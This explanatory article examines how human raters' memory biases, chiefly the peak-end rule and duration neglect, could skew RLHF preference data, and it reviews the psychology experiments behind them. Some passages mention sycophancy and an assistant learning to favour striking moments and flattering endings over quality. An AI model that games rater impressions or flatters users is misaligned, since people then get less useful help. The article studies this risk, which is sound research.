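# How memory biases in human raters distort preference data for training AI assistants

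## How human judgments become training data, and where memory enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge favourably. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good example answers. The preference data are the recorded judgments (votes, choices and ratings). A rater is anyone whose judgment enters those data, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

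Some raters judge a text in front of them, while others judge a finished conversation or several weeks of use and have to rely partly on memory. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last moment, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. If raters do the same, an assistant trained on their judgments could learn to supply striking moments and pleasant endings at the expense of the rest. How likely that is depends on how the judgments are made and how training uses them.

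### From judgments to a trained assistant

RLHF starts with collecting human judgments. Usually, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Developers ask for choices because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. In *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on practice as of 2026, Lambert treats this as a core reason the method works.

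The second step is to fit a reward model. Training an assistant involves far more answers than people could read, so developers train another model to stand in for the raters. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score that predicts human approval. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

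P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from recorded choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, a gap of about 1 fits the record best. Real datasets usually hold many different pairs with few judgments on each, so the training software adjusts the reward model to make each recorded choice more probable. Choices that had a low predicted probability cause larger adjustments. At a gap of 1, a rater who picks B narrows the gap about 2.7 times as much as a rater who picks A widens it.

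In the third step, the assistant writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers may combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted set of signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. No person reads most of the answers at this stage. If the reward model has learned a habit from the raters, good or bad, training passes it on to the assistant and can amplify it.

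### What the rater can see and what the rater must recall

Voting on a single answer requires little recall of that answer, which is usually still on the screen. But the voter has to judge it against a standard from memory, such as what earlier answers were like or what they had hoped for. Votes are also voluntary. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that unrequested feedback should be interpreted differently from requested feedback, because a user who bothers to vote probably feels strongly. Users also choose when to vote, so a thumbs-up under the final answer may be a verdict on the whole conversation.

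A single vote, such as a thumbs-up, doesn't compare two responses, so it does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) handled this by training separate models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes how Meta trains the AI characters in its messaging apps.

When a rater chooses between two answers, both are normally on the screen and the rater can go back and forth. The rater has to remember the first answer only while reading the second, which takes almost no memory for two short paragraphs but more for two long reports. Such comparisons are the standard form of training data. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Even Anthropic's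 early eight-point scale, on which raters marked how strongly they preferred one answer, was reduced to a binary label.

In longer conversations, developers normally collect a preference only on the answer to the final prompt, according to Lambert. When raters judge every turn (each message from the assistant), the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose. Meta's annotators worked in both ways, as Nie and colleagues describe. Some read a finished conversation and judged its last response. Others chatted with the character themselves and judged each response as it came, so they gave momentary ratings, which are judgments made during an experience. Either way, they judged a response on the screen, with the conversation history available above it.

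In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between two AI answers shown side by side and then justify their choice on a new page. On four trials per person, the new page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants gave no sign of noticing 91% of the 200 swaps. Forgetting may not fully explain this, since some may have noticed and kept quiet, and others may have had no real preference. Participants could see both answers when they made their original choices, so the result is not evidence that memory distorted those choices. It does suggest that a rater who judges even a minute after the answers leave the screen has much less to go on.

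A rating of a whole conversation is a retrospective rating, a single judgment given after the experience has ended. The transcript may still be available, but the rater doesn't have to reread it. Anthropic's early collection interface included such a rating of overall quality next to the choice between answers. Metz and colleagues describe a problem they call partial coverage. A person may rate a whole episode while thinking of only one salient part, and a system that takes the rating at face value then applies it to the whole episode.

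Ratings of individual turns are still open to memory bias if they are collected late. For the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), a test set of planning tasks such as recipes and travel, 115 participants held 1,833 conversations with assistants and labelled their satisfaction with 8,060 individual turns. They filled in the questionnaire after each conversation was over, so their ratings are retrospective, though they look like reactions recorded during the conversation. Even a participant with the transcript open already knows how the conversation turned out.

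A survey after days or weeks of use demands the most of memory. The respondent must recall which conversations took place and how they went, then form a single opinion of them all. Companies do follow users over such periods, but mostly by tracking their behaviour. OpenAI looked at usage patterns in small trials before a launch, and Nie and colleagues compared versions by a week of engagement. Recording usage doesn't require users to recall anything, although their decision to return presumably depends on what they remember.

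Raters therefore rely on memory least when they vote or choose between side-by-side answers, more when they rate a conversation, and most when they answer a survey. Training weights these kinds of feedback in roughly the opposite order, with most of the weight on choices between visible answers. This is a reason to expect the largest memory effects outside the standard data. It is hard to be more exact because, as Lambert notes, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it as of 2026.

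### Random error and systematic error

Many rater mistakes do little harm. Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer A to B, and that one rater in five picks at random without reading. A's share falls to 58%. The fitted gap between A and B shrinks slightly, but A stays ahead, and more data make the 58% estimate more precise.

Now suppose that everyone reads carefully but judges afterwards from memory, and that a memorable closing line adds 0.5 to B's score in every rater's mind (an invented figure, for illustration). A's original 60% share corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in A's favour. With the addition, B leads by 0.09 and A's share drops to just under 48%. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so either answer could come out ahead. With 10,000, it is half a point, so B would almost certainly come out ahead, even though the same raters would have put it second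 with everything in view.

Metz and colleagues treat precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback. Feedback is precise if repeated measurements agree and unbiased if they don't consistently err in one direction, so a dataset can be precise but badly biased.

Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in a sample. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a single label drawn at random from the three. Tested on unanimous pairs, the two models predicted the preferred answer 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, up from 66.8% before training. Ordinary disagreement between annotators therefore had almost no effect on accuracy. But the test could not detect a bias that all three annotators shared, because the unanimous labels would contain it too.

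Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found rater error that does not average out. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters' scores had been scattered evenly around everyone else's, removing them would have left the averages about the same. The finding concerns inconsistency in general and does not isolate the effect of memory.

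The standard formula has no place for a shared lean. Many versions of it multiply the score gap by a number β, which stands for how reliably raters follow their own preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 1 this is the formula above, and at β = 0 both answers are equally likely to be chosen. For any positive β, the higher-scoring answer is more likely to be chosen. A low β can therefore describe careless raters, but not a shared bias that leads most raters to choose the answer they would otherwise score lower. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises a fixed β for treating every departure from the scores as uniform noise, when cognitive biases depend on the situation and have a direction.

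A bias can survive averaging even when raters don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, though they present the stress effect as a hypothesis and have not measured it. Averaging removes the effect of a rater's condition if it pushes judgments in all directions around a stable preference, but not if the condition is common and keeps pushing judgments the same way. Memory could well have the second kind of effect, because a moment vivid enough to stay with one rater will probably stay with many.

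### Memory among the other biases

Many rater biases have nothing to do with memory. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's views, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. A rater can prefer the longer of two answers while both are in full view, but a memory effect requires something to be out of view or no longer fresh in the rater's mind.

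Researchers can try to separate the effects of memory from raters' actual preferences by keeping the content fixed and varying what raters can see or when they judge. If long answers win under all conditions, raters like length. If a strong ending helps only when people judge from memory, memory is the more likely cause. Another test is to move a good turn from the middle of a conversation to its end, provided the conversation still makes sense.

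Memory effects are hard to separate from other causes in data collected for other purposes. Prefix bias resembles a primacy effect, in which raters give extra weight to what came first, but a rater who stops reading early would produce the same bias without forgetting anything. Similarly, a rater may approve of a compliment in the last turn because it is flattering or because it came last.

Giving extra weight to one moment is not always a mistake. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), a paper on learning from people's choices between recorded behaviours, explicitly assumes that the rater assesses each step separately and adds them all up with equal weight. It cites the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt this assumption. But equal weight can be the wrong standard for judging an assistant. A user who wanted a program repaired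 has good reason to care most about whether it ran at the end. A fairer benchmark is the judgment the same rater would give with the whole exchange in view and time to go through it.

That benchmark is less reliable when raters have no existing view. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that people often lack a settled preference and form one when asked, based on whatever is salient at the time. Memory then helps shape the preference, so there is no undistorted version to recover. The benchmark is safest for answers that differ clearly in quality, where raters plausibly hold stable views.

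With these reservations, a memory effect can be treated as a quantity m added to the gap r(A) − r(B). The questions are whether m has a consistent sign, for example favouring whichever conversation ends better, and how large it is next to the real differences in quality. An m of 0.1 would hardly matter when one answer is right and the other wrong, but it could decide a near tie. Preference datasets seldom contain enough information to calculate m. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe, they typically record the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but usually leave out what the rater had seen before and how long they had been working.

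## How people summarise an experience from memory

A rater who scores a finished conversation has to turn many moments into one number. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues began comparing people's overall ratings of an experience with ratings they had given during it. They used short films, cold water and medical procedures, and later researchers added pictures and music. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so they can show which moments tend to dominate a summary, but not how much this matters in preference data.

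### Total utility and remembered utility

The standard vocabulary comes from *Back to Bentham?* by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997). They call the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment its instant utility, and a momentary rating is a way of measuring it. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over the whole episode. With equally long moments and ratings u₁ to uₙ:

total utility = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

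Remembered utility is the person's own judgement of the episode afterwards, which a retrospective rating records. It can differ from total utility because a researcher calculates total utility from the momentary ratings, not from that later judgement.

The peak-end rule predicts remembered utility from just two of the momentary ratings:

score = (peak + end) / 2

In the peak-end rule, the peak is the most intense rating, and the end is the last rating or the average of the last few. The formula doesn't include the number of moments, so the rule implies duration neglect, meaning that a long episode and a short one get the same score if their peaks and endings match.

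Take two invented conversations of six turns each, in which a user rates every turn from −5 to +5:

| Conversation | Ratings by turn | Total | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 16 | 2.67 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 3 | 11 | 1.83 | (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 |

Conversation A is good until it tails off at the end. Conversation B is mediocre until it improves in the fifth turn. The user liked A better in four of the six turns, and A has the higher total and mean, but B has the higher peak-end score.

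Deleting A's last turn, which the user rated 1 (mildly good), lowers the total from 16 to 15 but raises the peak-end score from 2 to 3. This violates what Kahneman and his colleagues call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a good moment should never make an episode worse and adding a bad one should never make it better. The mean also violates it, rising from 2.67 to 3. A person whose ratings violate the principle might therefore be averaging all the moments instead of following the peak-end rule.

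### The founding experiments

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students a series of film clips. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as one of a puppy playing with a flower, and six were unpleasant, such as one of an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one of the two. While watching, students moved a knob to show how they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

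Tripling the length of the pleasant clips did not reliably change the overall ratings, which averaged 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones. Longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings (65.3 against 55.2), but students had also felt worse and worse as those clips went on. Once the researchers controlled for the peak and the end, the correlation between length and overall rating was close to zero for both kinds of clip. Peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.76.

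This is good evidence for duration neglect but weaker evidence for the peak-end formula. Fredrickson and Kahneman had picked clips without a plot, during which viewers' feelings stayed fairly steady. When feelings barely change, the peak, the end and the average are nearly the same number. They also calculated average feeling but set it aside because it added no new information.

A stronger test needs an experience whose ending differs from the rest. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial was the same for the first 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to about 15°C without telling the student. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant.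 Half the students did the long trial first. All of them expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial, although anyone who wanted to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. Students had reported their discomfort during the trials on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points in the extra half minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief. The peak-end formula fits this split. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the first group's score was about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. For the second group, the two trials had similar peaks and endings, so their scores would also be similar.

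When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new students and no momentary ratings, 24 chose the long trial, so the ratings had not created the preference. In the main experiment, most students recalled the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, although it contained all the discomfort of the short trial and more. On average they knew which trial had lasted longer, but their choices correlated at 0.80 with remembered discomfort and only 0.16 with remembered duration. A possible alternative to the formula is that people respond to improvement itself, since discomfort was falling as the long trial ended. Kahneman and colleagues also acknowledge this influence.

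Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the body. Patients reported their pain every minute and later judged the total. For colonoscopy, this judgment had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and end pain but only 0.03 with duration, although examinations lasted from a few minutes to over an hour.

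The study also included people judging someone else's experience, as paid annotators often do. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain minute by minute, and the peak and end of those estimates predicted the patients' later verdicts about as well (0.71). Physicians also judged whether each patient should have had more anaesthetic, and their answers were almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in discomfort.

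Correlations like these can't establish that a gentler ending improves the memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the physician left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff learned which version to perform only when the examination reached its final stage, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. Patients did not know that there were two versions. Pain and remembered discomfort are on scales from 0 to 10:

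| Measure | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended ending made the memory less unpleasant by half a point. The peak-end formula, applied to the group averages, predicts a similar fall, from 5.3 to 4.85, whereas average pain fell by only 0.2. The margin of error on the half point is nearly 0.4 in either direction, so the result is compatible with both figures. Across individual patients, average pain predicted remembered discomfort best, with a correlation of 0.56, against 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory a little, but it gives no reason to think that patients ignored the rest of the experience.

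The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they needed this one and what it found. With that adjustment, the extended ending raised the odds of returning by 41% (confidence interval 2% to 96%).

### How memory could produce the pattern

Fredrickson and Kahneman liken memory to a handful of snapshots. Because snapshots don't record duration, people can average their impressions of them but can't weight each part of the experience by its length, as they could if they replayed it like a film. Many of the snapshots are plausibly of intense moments, because these are salient and come to mind easily. In their 1997 paper, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe the result as a collage, a representative moment that people assemble from several real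 ones and use in place of the whole episode.

Part of the effect seems to arise when people form the judgment, even if they have forgotten nothing. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which both 1993 papers describe, participants read a short list of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments. A list of three or four numbers is easy to remember, so participants probably had the information and didn't use it.

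Attention can apparently correct this. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that when people choose directly between a long and a short series of this kind, they almost always pick the one with less discomfort. Seeing the two together makes the extra minutes easy to notice. If raters of AI conversations behave similarly, they may not weigh the middle of a transcript, even when it is on the screen, unless something directs them to it.

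Recency could favour endings even if raters don't rely on snapshots. If a rater averages all the turns, but each new turn halves the weight of every earlier one, A scores 1.98 and B scores 2.78. B wins even though the peak gets no special weight. If earlier turns fade more slowly, with each new turn removing only a fifth of their weight, A wins by 2.46 to 2.19.

People seem to give a last moment more weight when they regard it as the ending, so fading does not explain everything about endings. In a study by Fredrickson that the film-clip paper summarises, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some believed they would not meet again, and others expected to continue another day. People who thought the relationship was over had an overall view of it that closely matched how they had felt in the last session. The others showed no such match, even though they had heard the same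 amount of conversation just as recently. A user who gives a rating halfway through a task may therefore treat the latest turn differently from one who has finished.

Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, used a computational model to try to estimate how much each part of an experience counts in the overall judgement. Working memory is the small store of information a person can keep active at one time. In their experiment, 66 men rated photographs of women for attractiveness, and on a later day rated their overall satisfaction with sequences of four or seven of the photographs. A plain average of the individual ratings predicted overall satisfaction better than the peak-end formula did, though the peak and the end each still had some predictive power.

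Averaging every picture in a long sequence would take too much memory, so Lim and colleagues also tested models with memory limits. One model counts only the pictures within a recent window. It did better on long sequences, which they tested with a 100-picture task, but it could not explain how a striking picture keeps its influence after leaving the window. In another model, every picture loses weight gradually, at a rate that depends on how much the participant liked it. Participants' estimated rates of fading correlated with their performance on a separate memory task, which supports a role for working memory. Lim and colleagues preferred a model that combines the window with preference-dependent fading. In such a model, the excellent fifth turn of conversation B could count for more both because it is recent and because it was well liked.

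*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) reports a similar result for music. In the study, 54 students reported the intensity of their emotions while they listened to 11 songs, then rated each song as a whole. The average intensity influenced the overall rating most, and the peaks and the ending made substantial contributions of their own.

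A mixture of this kind can still reverse a preference. If a rater's verdict combines the mean and the peak-end score, B overtakes A once the peak-end score carries more than 36% of the weight. A reversal can therefore happen even when raters remember and consider most of the conversation, but only if the two conversations have fairly close averages and the peaks and endings favour the one with the lower average.

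People may also rebuild a feeling from their general idea of an experience. In a second film study, with 96 students, Fredrickson and Kahneman told half the students in advance that they would have to rank the clips. The rest learned this only after seeing them all. The two groups ranked the unpleasant clips in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85) but agreed less about the pleasant ones (0.58). Students who ranked from memory placed a clip of a puppy higher, and one of waves breaking on a beach lower, than the other group did. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that these students were responding to the idea of each film, and a puppy with a flower is a more appealing idea than a beach. Raters might likewise favour an AI conversation that is easy to describe attractively ("it planned my whole holiday"), whatever its peak and ending were like.

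### Which judgment should count

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think that a retrospective judgment can be mistaken in much the same way as a piece of grammar or logic. They set out conditions under which the sum is the correct answer:

- Adding a neutral period, neither good nor bad, leaves the value of an episode unchanged.
- Improving any single moment never lowers the value of the episode.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole, regardless of what comes before or after it.

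Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that the better episode is the one with the larger sum v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ), where v converts each rating into a value and v(0) = 0. The values add up mainly because of the third condition, separability, which says that the worth of each part doesn't depend on its neighbours. Under the first condition, a good minute followed by a neutral one is worth the same as a neutral minute followed by a good one, so the same function v applies at every point.

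Adding up the raw ratings also requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal amounts of value, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4. A's higher total depends on this. Suppose that v(1) = 1 and v(3) = 3, as before, but leave v(4) open. A is worth 16 and B is worth 7 + v(4), so B is better whenever v(4) is greater than 9. A user might well value the 4 that highly if B's fifth turn finally solved the problem. In that case, preferring B is not an error, even for someone who accepts summation.

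The two conversations are harder to judge than the cold-water trials. The long trial contained everything in the short trial plus more pain, so it could not be the better choice, however one values pain. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for it a mistake, and add that students would surely have taken a dry towel after 60 seconds if someone had offered one. Conversation B has a higher peak and a better ending than A, and whether these make up for its four mediocre turns is a question of value.

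Critics object to summation mainly because it ignores the order of moments. If B were reversed to 3, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, its total would still be 11, but most people would presumably prefer the version that improves. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers separability and this neutrality about time the most philosophically doubtful parts of the theory. Fredrickson (2000), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, argues that researchers should study the personal meaning of particular moments. As Schäfer and colleagues summarise this view, people learn from a peak how good or bad an experience can get, and from an ending that they can get through it. Giving these moments extra weight could then be a sensible use of information.

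Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin have a partial answer. They accept that the value of an activity depends on what came before. For example, a strenuous walk is less attractive after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. But the person will also enjoy the walk less, so the momentary rating already includes the effect. This reasoning covers what people feel at the time, but not what they learn later. A user may rate a confident answer 3 in the second turn and discover in the sixth that it was wrong. The user's final judgment can take that into account, but the sum of the momentary ratings still includes the 3.

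Mitrouchev raises a related problem with the zero point. Summation only works if "neither good nor bad" means the same thing throughout, but people adapt to their circumstances, and someone who can now afford caviar may get less pleasure from tuna. Likewise, a user who is used to excellent answers might give a 1 to an answer they would once have given a 3.

Others defend remembered utility because people live with their memories and act on them. Kahneman moved towards this position, saying in a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes that he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and care more about the story they remember than about happiness from moment to moment. Memories are also the only part of past experience that can guide a later choice.

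Neither point shows that remembered utility is all that matters. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters, but he would be better off using the safe one. The pleasure of remembering can also count towards an experience's total utility. Kahneman and his colleagues treat a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories as a single extended outcome.

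Their theory is also limited to cases where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are the right measure. People use AI assistants for many reasons besides pleasure, and an unwelcome correction may help a user more than a pleasant answer does.

### Longer medical procedures as a test case

The colonoscopy trial makes the dispute a practical question of whether doctors should prolong an uncomfortable procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. In a 1993 paper, Kahneman and colleagues pointed out that few patients would agree to extra pain if a doctor described the plan, whereas patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. Doctors normally regard a choice based on personal experience as better informed than one based on a description, but here the patient's memory of the experience is faulty. The paper leaves open which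 preference should prevail.

Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues mostly against prolonging procedures to improve how patients remember them. Doing so could benefit patients by encouraging them to return for screening, and earlier diagnosis would free resources for others. But patients would probably regard extra pain with no immediate medical benefit as significant, so doctors ought to tell them about it. Telling them might remove the effect on memory, as can happen with a placebo, but nobody has tested this. A doctor who says nothing takes away the patient's chance to refuse, which Armitage considers unacceptably paternalistic.

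Armitage also rejects a defence based on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an action with a harmful side effect. The doctrine requires that the harm is not the means to the benefit, but here the added discomfort is the means. The benefit must also be unobtainable without the harm, yet there are other ways to persuade patients to return, and reducing pain at its peak may improve the memory more than changing the end.

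The case for prolonging the procedure is weaker than Armitage makes it. He reports that significantly more patients returned after the longer version, but he doesn't mention that the difference was significant only after statistical adjustment. The harm was also small, since the longer version added about a minute on average. But the objection about consent does not depend on the size of either effect.

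When a rater prefers conversation B to conversation A from memory, the benchmark is what that rater would choose with both full conversations in view. The preference is sound if the rater would still choose B, perhaps because only B solved the problem. If the rater would switch to A, the summary they remembered probably left out too much.

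## How strong the peak-end effect is, and where it fails

Peaks and endings can reverse a preference only if they carry enough weight in the rater's overall judgment. Since the original experiments, psychologists have tried to measure that weight in everyday moods, a film, mental arithmetic and a vocabulary app. None of these studies involved conversations with an AI assistant, and their results depend heavily on whether the researchers compared the peak-end rule with a plain average.

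### A strong correlation that the average can match

*All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 results from earlier studies. Peaks and endings had a correlation of 0.581 with retrospective ratings (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. An earlier version of the work, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), found almost the same correlation, 0.57, from 85 studies of peaks and 95 of endings.

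The meta-analysis also supports duration neglect, since the length of an experience had an effect close to zero. Peaks and endings predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the overall trend or the amount of variation, but only about as well as the plain average of all the moments.

Given that last result, the 0.581 correlation does not by itself show that people give extra weight to the peak and the ending. Both are part of the average and usually resemble the rest of the experience, so a person who weighed every moment equally would also give ratings that correlate with the peak-end score.

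Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 momentary happiness ratings from 1,889 people in Germany and Poland over four weeks. Participants' mean ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with their best moment and 0.63 with their last. From these figures and the spread of the ratings, the correlation between the mean and the peak-end score works out at about 0.72. So if all the participants had reported their own average perfectly, they would have seemed to follow the peak-end rule more closely than people in the meta-analysis did.

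Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two reasons for this overlap. First, people react differently to the same things, so someone who is easily pleased tends to have a higher peak, ending and average. Second, feelings carry over from one moment to the next, so the last moment resembles those before it. Both reasons probably apply to AI conversations. An assistant that misunderstands a request in the second turn may well still misunderstand it in the sixth. In that case, raters who follow the peak-end rule and raters who average will mostly prefer the same conversations.

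### What peaks and endings add to the average

A better test includes all three measures in one equation:

retrospective rating = a + b × mean + c × peak + d × end

The weights c and d should be zero if people simply average, and positive if peaks and endings have influence beyond their contribution to the mean. Researchers usually report standardised weights, so a weight of 0.1 for the peak means that the retrospective rating rises by a tenth of a standard deviation when the peak rises by one standard deviation and the other two measures stay the same. This test needs many participants because it is hard to separate the effects of measures that rise and fall together. According to Scharbert and colleagues, most earlier studies of everyday well-being had fewer than 80.

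Their own participants received four or five prompts a day and rated their happiness from 1 to 6. After four weeks, all of them rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." In three of the four samples, participants also answered one of two further questions, which the researchers assigned at random. One asked how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, and the other asked them to estimate their average response to the daily prompts. An asterisk marks weights that differ reliably from zero:

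| Measure | In general | Past four weeks | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,889 | 411 | 374 |
| Mean | 0.52* | 0.47* | 0.67* |
| Best moment | 0.13* | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Last moment | 0.14* | 0.10* | 0.04 |
| Best week | 0.17* | −0.04 | 0.21* |
| Last week | 0.13* | 0.20* | 0.05 |

The rows for weeks come from separate equations, in which the mean had a weight of 0.40 to 0.49.

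The mean had by far the largest weight for every question. The simple correlations overstate the effect of the last moment, as the last column shows. Participants' estimates of their average response had a correlation of 0.50 with their last momentary rating, but the last moment's weight was only 0.04 when the mean was also in the equation.

For the general question, peaks and endings had some extra influence. Adding them raised the share of variation explained only slightly, from 45.7% to 48.1%, but a single moment could still count for much more than an ordinary one. Each participant gave about 70 momentary ratings. Converted back into scale points, one extra point on the last of these was associated with a general rating about 0.1 higher on a five-point scale. An extra point on an ordinary rating, which affects only the mean, was associated with an increase of less than 0.01.

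This doesn't show that people misremembered the four weeks, because the general question didn't ask about them. Someone who was in a good mood at the end of the study may have felt happier about life in general. When the question did ask about the four weeks, the last moment had a barely detectable effect, which was no longer statistically significant once Scharbert and colleagues accounted for whether a person's happiness had been rising or falling.

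The study may also underestimate peaks, because its scale could not separate a very good moment from an exceptional one. The best moment averaged 5.49 on a scale that stopped at 6, so roughly half or more of the participants must have given the top rating at least once.

When the comparison was between weeks rather than single moments, the best week influenced estimates of the average response, while the last week influenced ratings of the past four weeks. Scharbert and colleagues had set out two opposite expectations. A general question might encourage quick answers based on a few striking moments, or a specific question might lead people to recall particular memories and so introduce memory biases. The results for single moments fit the first expectation, but those for weeks don't clearly fit either.

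A laboratory study of mental effort found a gain of similar size. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) had 401 participants do mental arithmetic in five to nine blocks of about a minute each. Participants rated their effort and discomfort after each block, and rated their total effort and discomfort a few minutes after the last one. The hardest block always came somewhere in the middle, which helped to separate the peak from the ending.

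Recalled discomfort correlated 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and 0.86 with the average. Peak and end together explained variation that the average did not, 2.4 percentage points for discomfort and 3 for effort. The average also explained variation that peak and end did not, 3.8 points for discomfort and 3.4 for effort, so neither rule fully described how people judged the tasks. Duration again made no difference, even though the longest task had nearly twice as many blocks as the shortest and people were asked for a total.

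The first block added 2 points to what peak and end explained about discomfort, and 1.3 points to what they explained about effort. This looks like a primacy effect, which the peak-end formula leaves out.

Gains of two or three points are measured across a whole sample, and they will be small if most people's peaks and endings are close to their averages. Peaks and endings could affect the rating more in an unusual conversation, such as one with five mediocre turns and a brilliant sixth. The studies of happiness and mental effort include too few such contrasts to show how much more.

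### Whole days and a film with a plot

The peak-end rule predicts overall judgments less accurately when an experience has many different parts. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) used the Day Reconstruction Method, asking 2,435 people in the United States, France and Denmark to divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. An average of those feelings that gave longer episodes more weight best predicted their overall view of the day, and the way the day ended had no detectable influence.

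The success of this average is compatible with people neglecting the total duration of an experience, because doubling the length of every episode would leave the average unchanged. But if they really judged the day this way, they must have taken the relative lengths of its episodes into account.

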